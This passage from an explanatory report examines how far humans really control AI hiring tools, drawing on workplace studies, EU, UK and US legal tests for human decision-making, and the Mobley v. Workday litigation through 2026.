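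Never learning a skill, though, may weaken human control as much as forgetting it. The director who spotted the stray rubric item had 27 years' experience and had presumably written many rubrics himself. Someone who has only ever approved a chatbot's rubrics would find it harder to see what was wrong with one. Employers could miss this problem for years, because people who learned without chatbots are still there to catch mistakes.

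Some participants also gained skills. A senior recruiter learned Excel from ChatGPT, which wrote complicated formulas for her and explained why they failed. She can now write a common lookup formula by herself. The recruiter with the prompter uses AI to explain unfamiliar technologies in plain language, which helps her hold better conversations with candidates who would hang up if she mispronounced a name. But this use can also do harm, because by her own account she understands less than she could. In 2020, Li and colleagues also found that search software helped people new to recruiting by suggesting the terms that describe an unfamiliar job.

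Surati and colleagues recommend that employers add some steps that deliberately slow recruiters down, such as having them explain their reasoning before they see the AI's output. Buçinca and colleagues' tests of forcing steps give this recommendation some support. But such steps take time, and several recruiters already doubted that AI was saving them much.

One participant said AI saved 60% of the day. Another still did her own searches to find the best people. A third found that writing a two-paragraph prompt could take longer than the task. Surati and colleagues conclude that the gains are marginal and that employers may be ending up with worse candidates. The second conclusion rests largely on one recruiter, who blamed high turnover on candidates' use of AI. She may be right about her own clients, but she could not easily separate AI from the other reasons people leave a job. If the gains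 are small, employers are giving up recruiters' judgement and training for little benefit.

### What observers saw inside one company

Researchers can check these accounts by watching people work. *Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) reports preliminary findings from 726 hours of observation over seven months at a European consumer goods company. The company had more than 10,000 applicants a year for 100 graduate trainee posts. The researchers attended 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and also interviewed candidates, managers and staff.

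In 2018 the company had started using software that measured applicants' traits through games and gave each applicant a percentage match with the company's top performers. To keep a human in the loop, HR staff rejected people by hand instead of letting the system do it. They agreed on a fixed cut-off to treat everyone the same. An HR manager told a new colleague that they needed a very structured process and had to be objective.

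In practice, staff varied the cut-off. They could insist on a match of 85% for a popular programme in Germany but had to accept less for a less popular one in the UK. When an applicant fell just short, a colleague might ask whether they could give him a chance. One group of applicants reached the next stage without being screened by the algorithm, and one recruiter used the wrong algorithm for a week. A researcher who interviewed only the HR manager might have concluded that the cut-off was fixed. Staff had more control here than the official account suggested, though some of what they did came from confusion rather than judgement.

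People's control also depended on their position. HR staff could bend the cut-off, but managers could not simply bring back someone who had failed it. A sales manager wanted to hire his own intern, who was doing well in the job but had scored 30%. The manager was furious and argued that human assessment should take priority, but HR defended consistency and he could not hire the intern. Senior managers made the final hiring decisions, but the HR staff who applied the cut-off had more influence over who could receive an offer.

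At the later stages, human assessors sometimes went against the scores, rejecting some candidates with matches of 92%. The HR manager began to wonder whether the software worked, and the analytics manager asked whether the human assessment was reliable. Both doubts were reasonable, because a mismatch alone doesn't show which side is wrong. One applicant who had bypassed the algorithm received an offer in Spain, although the software would have rejected him. He turned it down, so nobody learned how he would have performed in the job.

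The software also affected managers who resisted it. Several feared that it would keep selecting the same kind of person, and they began to look for qualities it did not measure. One said he always assessed whether people let others speak, as well as whether they took the lead. He made his own judgements but had adjusted them to what he thought the software was doing, so measuring how often he agreed with it would make him look more independent than he was.

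HR staff also brought the software's findings into interviews. They showed senior managers a word cloud of each candidate's main traits and helped them prepare questions about those traits. They also told every final panel that, in the pilot, the company's assessors had tended to choose extraverts, while its top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The top-performer group had only 40 people, so this was weak evidence for telling managers that they overrate extraverts. This happened years before chatbots could write a rubric, but it fits what Surati and colleagues say about AI shaping the questions and criteria.

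The company's staff argued about the software's scores in meetings that researchers could attend. The same kind of influence would be harder to observe now, because a recruiter who accepts a chatbot's rubric at her desk doesn't discuss it with anyone. In a longer study, *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, van den Broek (2022) followed a vendor of hiring software and its main client for three years, and concludes that the effects of such software keep changing as people negotiate over how to use it.

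### When the results differ from everyone's intentions

Even observers may miss the combined effect of many small decisions. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) compares traditional and algorithmic hiring at one of Sweden's largest food retailers, using employment records and job applications. The company had wanted more diversity but ended up with less. The main reason was an unintended effect of how people and algorithms interacted, rather than bias in the algorithms.

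This result is a useful check on the interviews. Many of the recruiters who spoke to Surati and colleagues believed that AI would reduce bias, and someone who tested only the Swedish company's algorithms might have agreed. The comparison has weaknesses, because the vacancies or the economy may have changed at the same time as the company's system, and diversity is not a measure of how well people do the job. But it measures actual hires, which interviews cannot. The result is also the opposite of the one at Jobindex, where recruiters contacted a more balanced group of women and men than the software would have, so leaving people some control over an algorithm's results can evidently make those results either more or less diverse.

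## What courts and regulators count as a human decision

After software turns away 180 of the 200 applicants, the payroll recruiter reads the other 20 applications, ignores the scores and interviews whomever she likes. Whether the law treats this as human decision-making depends on where the employer is and which decision an applicant complains about. Depending on the law, the test is whether a person took part, what that person knew and could change, or how much the software affected the result.

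### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly consents. If the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can put their case, contest the result and ask for a person to step in.

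Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an employer can't escape it by having someone click on every rejection, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow that. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

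The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score estimating how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and the bank refused her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank decided. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective remedy, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made.

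The payroll recruiter's choice among the 20 seems safe to count as a human decision under this test, since she didn't use the scores. The 180 rejections look automated even without SCHUFA, because nobody reviewed them. The ruling matters more for an employer whose manager clicks to reject every applicant with a low score, because the score has in effect decided the outcome before the manager clicks.

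The ruling does not specify a percentage for "strongly." The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time, so an employer that interviews a third of its low-scoring applicants could argue that its case is different. SCHUFA was a separate company that sold its scores to lenders, whereas many hiring vendors process applications on an employer's instructions. A court might well treat the employer as making the automated decision in those cases.

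### Oversight as a design requirement

The EU's AI Act regulates the tool as well as the decision. It classes software for filtering applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk, and Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

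These duties are close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Software that hides the 180 rejected applicants from the recruiter would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. A vendor could address this by adding a button that shows every applicant, but Article 14 is much less clear about whether anyone has to use it.

The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks and don't materially influence decisions, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people. Scoring applicants on their suitability normally involves profiling, so a vendor whose system does this usually can't claim the exemption by arguing that the shortlist merely prepares the recruiter's choice.

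None of this binds employers yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for hiring systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on the subject.

### The UK's meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and used the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 to rewrite its Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

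The new test depends on what the person did and could do, so a click is not enough. The ICO could therefore class the red-rated rejections as solely automated even though a manager confirmed each one. It would presumably treat the 180 payroll applicants the same way and count the choice among the 20 as a human decision.

Whether a decision counts as human matters less in the UK than it used to, because the law now allows solely automated decisions more widely, with tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health information. However, the employer must tell the applicant about a solely automated decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer that wrongly believes its recruiters are meaningfully involved will therefore tend to leave out these safeguards.

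### New York City counts the weight of the score

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules recognise three ways in which a score, classification or recommendation can have this much influence:

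- the employer relies on it alone
- the employer gives it more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's conclusion

The payroll software probably meets the first description, because its score alone decided who reached the recruiter. An employer that shows recruiters every applicant might fall outside the law even if the score changes who gets the job. Suppose it gives 35% of the weight to experience, 35% to an interview and 30% to an AI score. Finalist A gets 70 for experience, 70 for the interview and 40 from the AI, while finalist B gets 65, 65 and 80. A would be ahead on the human marks alone, but the AI score puts B ahead by 69.5 to 61. The employer could still argue that the law doesn't apply, since the AI score had less weight than either of the other criteria.

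Employers decide for themselves whether a tool has enough influence to be covered by the law, and they don't have to publish their reasoning. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some had no such tool and others may have concluded that theirs fell outside the definition.

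In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Even full compliance would reveal little about human control, because the bias audits compare how the tool scores or selects different groups and don't examine what recruiters do with the results.

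### California's two answers and Colorado's third

California has two sets of rules that treat the person's role in opposite ways. The state's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to any automated system that makes an employment decision or facilitates a human one. A shortlist facilitates the recruiter's choice, so the rules cover the software even though she is free to choose among the 20 candidates.

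The state's privacy regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Employers that use such technology for hiring must comply from January 2027. The regulations do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The recruiter could meet all three conditions for the 20, but she meets none for the 180.

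The test in Colorado's 2024 AI law was whether the software's output was a "substantial factor" in a decision, meaning that it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. This resembles the influence that researchers measure, except that the output only has to be capable of changing the result. Legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 and kept revising it, so the 2024 wording is a useful example of a broad test but may not match what Colorado employers must do now.

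The table sets out how each test would probably treat the payroll case. Courts have not ruled on most of these questions.

| Test | What it looks at | Choice among the 20 | Rejection of the 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Human participation and reliance on the score | Human | Automated |
| EU AI Act | The overseer's power and knowledge | Oversight duties apply | Oversight duties apply and may be breached |
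| UK | The quality of human involvement | Human | Automated |
| New York City | The weight of the software's output | Outside the law | Covered |
| California, civil rights | Whether software assisted | Covered | Covered |
| California, privacy | The person's power, knowledge and analysis | Outside the rules | Covered |
| Colorado, 2024 wording | Whether the output could change the outcome | Covered | Covered |

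Every test reaches the 180 rejections, but they disagree about the recruiter's free choice from a list that software made.

### A rejection before two in the morning

The most closely watched American case on these questions is against a vendor, Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was turned down for all of them. One was a post at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

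Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because she thought the number and timing of the rejections made it plausible that software was rejecting Mobley automatically. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true. She did not find that Workday's software had rejected him or that it discriminates against anyone.

The timing is good evidence that nobody at Unum read his application closely, but much weaker evidence of what caused the rejection. Workday explained in a 2025 court filing that customers can set the software to reject, for example, everyone unwilling to relocate, and to send the email immediately. Such a rule involves no AI, but a rejection within the hour would look the same to the applicant whether it came from a rule like this or from a score.

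How much a run of 100 rejections proves depends on how often applicants usually succeed. If each application had a 2% chance of success, independent of the others, an applicant would fail 100 times in a row 13% of the time. With a 5% chance, it would happen about 0.6% of the time. Mobley's record would be unremarkable at 2% and suspicious at 5%, but in neither case would it show whether the reason was age, race, disability or something else.

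### The vendor's claim that customers keep control

Workday denies that its tools make hiring decisions. Its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", a spokesperson told the technology site ITPro in *'The claims in the suit are false'*. According to the 2025 filing, customers choose whether to switch on the AI features, may ignore their output, and can open every application. Some read applications one at a time, and others sort applicants into groups and reject them in bulk. Workday says it emphasises the importance of human decision-making and does not prescribe any method of review.

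If this is accurate, customers have formal authority, and Workday's software, unlike the payroll software, does not hide applicants. Customers' actual control depends on how often their recruiters open the applications, which the filing does not state. Its account of what customers can do comes from a single declaration.

Workday has also described its product differently to buyers. According to Mobley's complaint, Workday promised on its website to cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", where dispositioning means deciding what happens to an application. The two descriptions can both be true if the customer writes every rule the software carries out, but they conflict if the software's own assessment of a candidate triggers the result.

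### Software as the employer's agent

American discrimination law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. In the 2024 order, Judge Lin held that a software vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. This holds whether a person or a program performs the function. She dismissed the claim that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley did not allege that it finds workers for employers.

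She illustrated the limit with an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's software, as Mobley describes it, does more than apply the employer's criteria by rote, because it recommends some candidates and rejects others.

The judge also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without the employers knowing. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. This is the strongest part of the ruling because it deals with a case in which people at every employer make the final choice in good faith but have no control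 over the screening, which matters most to the rejected applicants.

The spreadsheet example is harder to apply to newer tools. When a chatbot writes a rubric and interviewers fill it in, the case resembles the spreadsheet because the employer has formally adopted the criteria and people award every mark. But if nobody at the employer thought about the criteria, it is odd to say that the software merely carried out the employer's wishes. The order was about screening tools and doesn't settle this.

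The court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. It allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed. Under that theory, a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even if no one intended it to.

### Taking part without rejecting anyone

The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday had argued that no such group could exist, because its software never recommends anyone. Judge Lin replied that the claim concerns software that participates in decisions, not only software that rejects people automatically. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job advertisement and shows the employer a rating of strong, good, fair or low. An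 applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, even if a person then read the application and rejected it.

An applicant belongs to the group if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically. The judge left the two sides to work out whether anything below "strong" counts as no recommendation.

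The definition does not depend on how much attention the recruiter paid to the rating. In the judge's view, whether the system puts older applicants at a disadvantage has the same answer for the whole group, however much weight each employer gave its output. She saw the injury as having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who want the court to stop the practice need not show that they would have got the job, though they may have to show more to claim money.

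A payroll applicant whom the software left off the shortlist could therefore join such a claim even if the recruiter ignored the scores and chose freely. Of all the tests considered here, this one depends least on what the recruiter did. The legal standard at this stage was also low. The order's only immediate effect was to allow notices to go out, and Workday could later ask the court to break up the group.

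### The case in 2026

Judge Lin has since allowed more of the case to proceed, but she still has not decided whether any of the allegations is true. In March 2026 she ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, according to the trade publication HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the question of whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under that law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

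In her ruling of 22 June 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law could not protect people outside the state who had applied for jobs outside it. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that she did so because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its Californian headquarters. According to HR Dive, Workday had not disputed that it designed and controlled the tools there. On this reasoning, when a recruiter in Texas rejects a Texan for a job in Texas, part of that decision may still have taken place in California, where the software was designed and controlled.

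In the same ruling, the judge let a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer proceed with a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps in employment history. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

In September the plaintiffs asked to bring a class action over race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday's tools apply common screening logic across employers, so one trial could establish whether the tools discriminate, according to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday replied on 10 November. It opposed the class action, which could include millions of people, and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de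 IA* (2026). She had not ruled on either request when Infobae reported.

Workday now also uses human control as a procedural argument. It says that if recruiters at each employer use the tools in their own way, no single trial can produce answers that apply to everyone. A court could accept this without finding that any recruiter had much control, because even employers that use the tools carelessly may do so in different ways. Workday asks that people who leave the group remain free to sue individually, but few rejected applicants could afford to.

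Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a post on a little-known blog, summarises the filings and gives further details that need checking against the originals. Workday reportedly says there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It reportedly also says the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not.

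If those numbers are right, rejections alone are weaker evidence against the software, because applicants were also failing where the AI was off. But the numbers don't show that the software is fair, since people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, wherever they applied. A fair comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants for similar jobs, with and without the feature. According to the blog, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over did not include it. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

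### How broad the test should be

The argument for broad tests is that employers can easily satisfy narrow ones. If the law exempts any decision that a person confirms, an employer can add a confirmation step and change nothing else. The experiments in which people followed biased advice suggest that the person would often confirm biased recommendations. Applicants also rarely know whether software scored them, so a rule requiring them to prove how a recruiter used the score would defeat many sound claims.

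Employers and vendors have reasonable objections. Bias audits and lawsuits cost money even if the tool does no harm, and rather than pay, a small firm may give up useful software and go back to hurried human judgements, which may be no fairer and which nobody audits. Broad tests also leave people unsure what the law covers. After two years of litigation, the judge in the Workday case had still not settled whether a "good" match counts as a recommendation. A vendor may also face claims over settings that its customers chose and it never saw.

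One objection to broad tests is that they give employers no credit for real human control. If the law treats software the same way whether or not a recruiter reads the rejected applications, the employer has one less reason to pay her to read them. Narrow tests provide that reason, but they also reward pretending to read them.

The two kinds of test suit different duties. Influence seems the right basis for deciding which tools an employer must test and disclose, since a tool can do harm even when the recruiter is conscientious. Whether the employer may tell an applicant that a human made the decision should, it seems, depend on the person's power and knowledge. California's rules already use the tests in roughly this way, though two agencies wrote them and neither agency's rules refer to the other's test.

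The effect of any test depends on who enforces it. The law firm Duane Morris notes that President Trump issued an executive order in 2025 against disparate impact claims, at least those brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. This makes private lawsuits such as Mobley's more important in the United States.

### What a lawsuit could bring to light

Researchers depend on companies that volunteer their records, but a court can order a company to hand them over. According to the 2025 order, Workday can see which customers have switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up the rating an applicant received. Its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' personal data except under a court order. If an applicant's age is missing, their graduation year might be used to estimate it. Workday estimated that customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through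 its platform since September 2020, so even a small fraction of them would be a far larger sample than in any study of hiring software so far.

With these records, an expert could estimate how much the ratings change what recruiters do. Suppose an employer switched on Candidate Skills Match in January 2024. The expert could run the tool on applications from 2023, when recruiters had no ratings, to see who it would have rated "low". If recruiters interviewed 6% of those people in 2023 and 2% of similar applicants once they could see the ratings, the ratings probably influenced the recruiters. If the share stayed at 6%, Workday's claim about customer control would look much stronger. The employer might have changed its recruiters or its vacancies at the same time, so the expert would need to repeat the comparison at many employers that switched the tool on at different dates.

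Such records might also show whether anyone opened the applications rated "low" before rejecting them, and how long that took. Survey estimates of how often employers reject people without looking at their applications vary widely, and logs from hundreds of employers could largely settle the question for one widely used product.

The public may never see most of this, because the parties could settle or the court could keep the records confidential. A 2026 ruling in the case ordered Workday to give the government some of its workforce reports, but in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Duane Morris also reads the ruling as guidance on how companies can protect their bias-testing data. Cases against employers may reveal even less. In *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) cite two recent decisions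 showing that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

A different kind of claim might give applicants information without requiring them to prove discrimination. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* describes a lawsuit that job applicants filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, another hiring platform, under the federal law on credit reports. They say the company compiled reports on them and used the reports to rank them for employers. The law requires those who use such reports to check their accuracy, disclose them and correct disputed data. If the court agrees that the law applies, a rejected applicant could find out what information the software gave the recruiter and point out mistakes, such as a job title it failed to recognise. The recruiter would then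 learn about some of the people missing from her shortlist, but only those who asked to see their reports.
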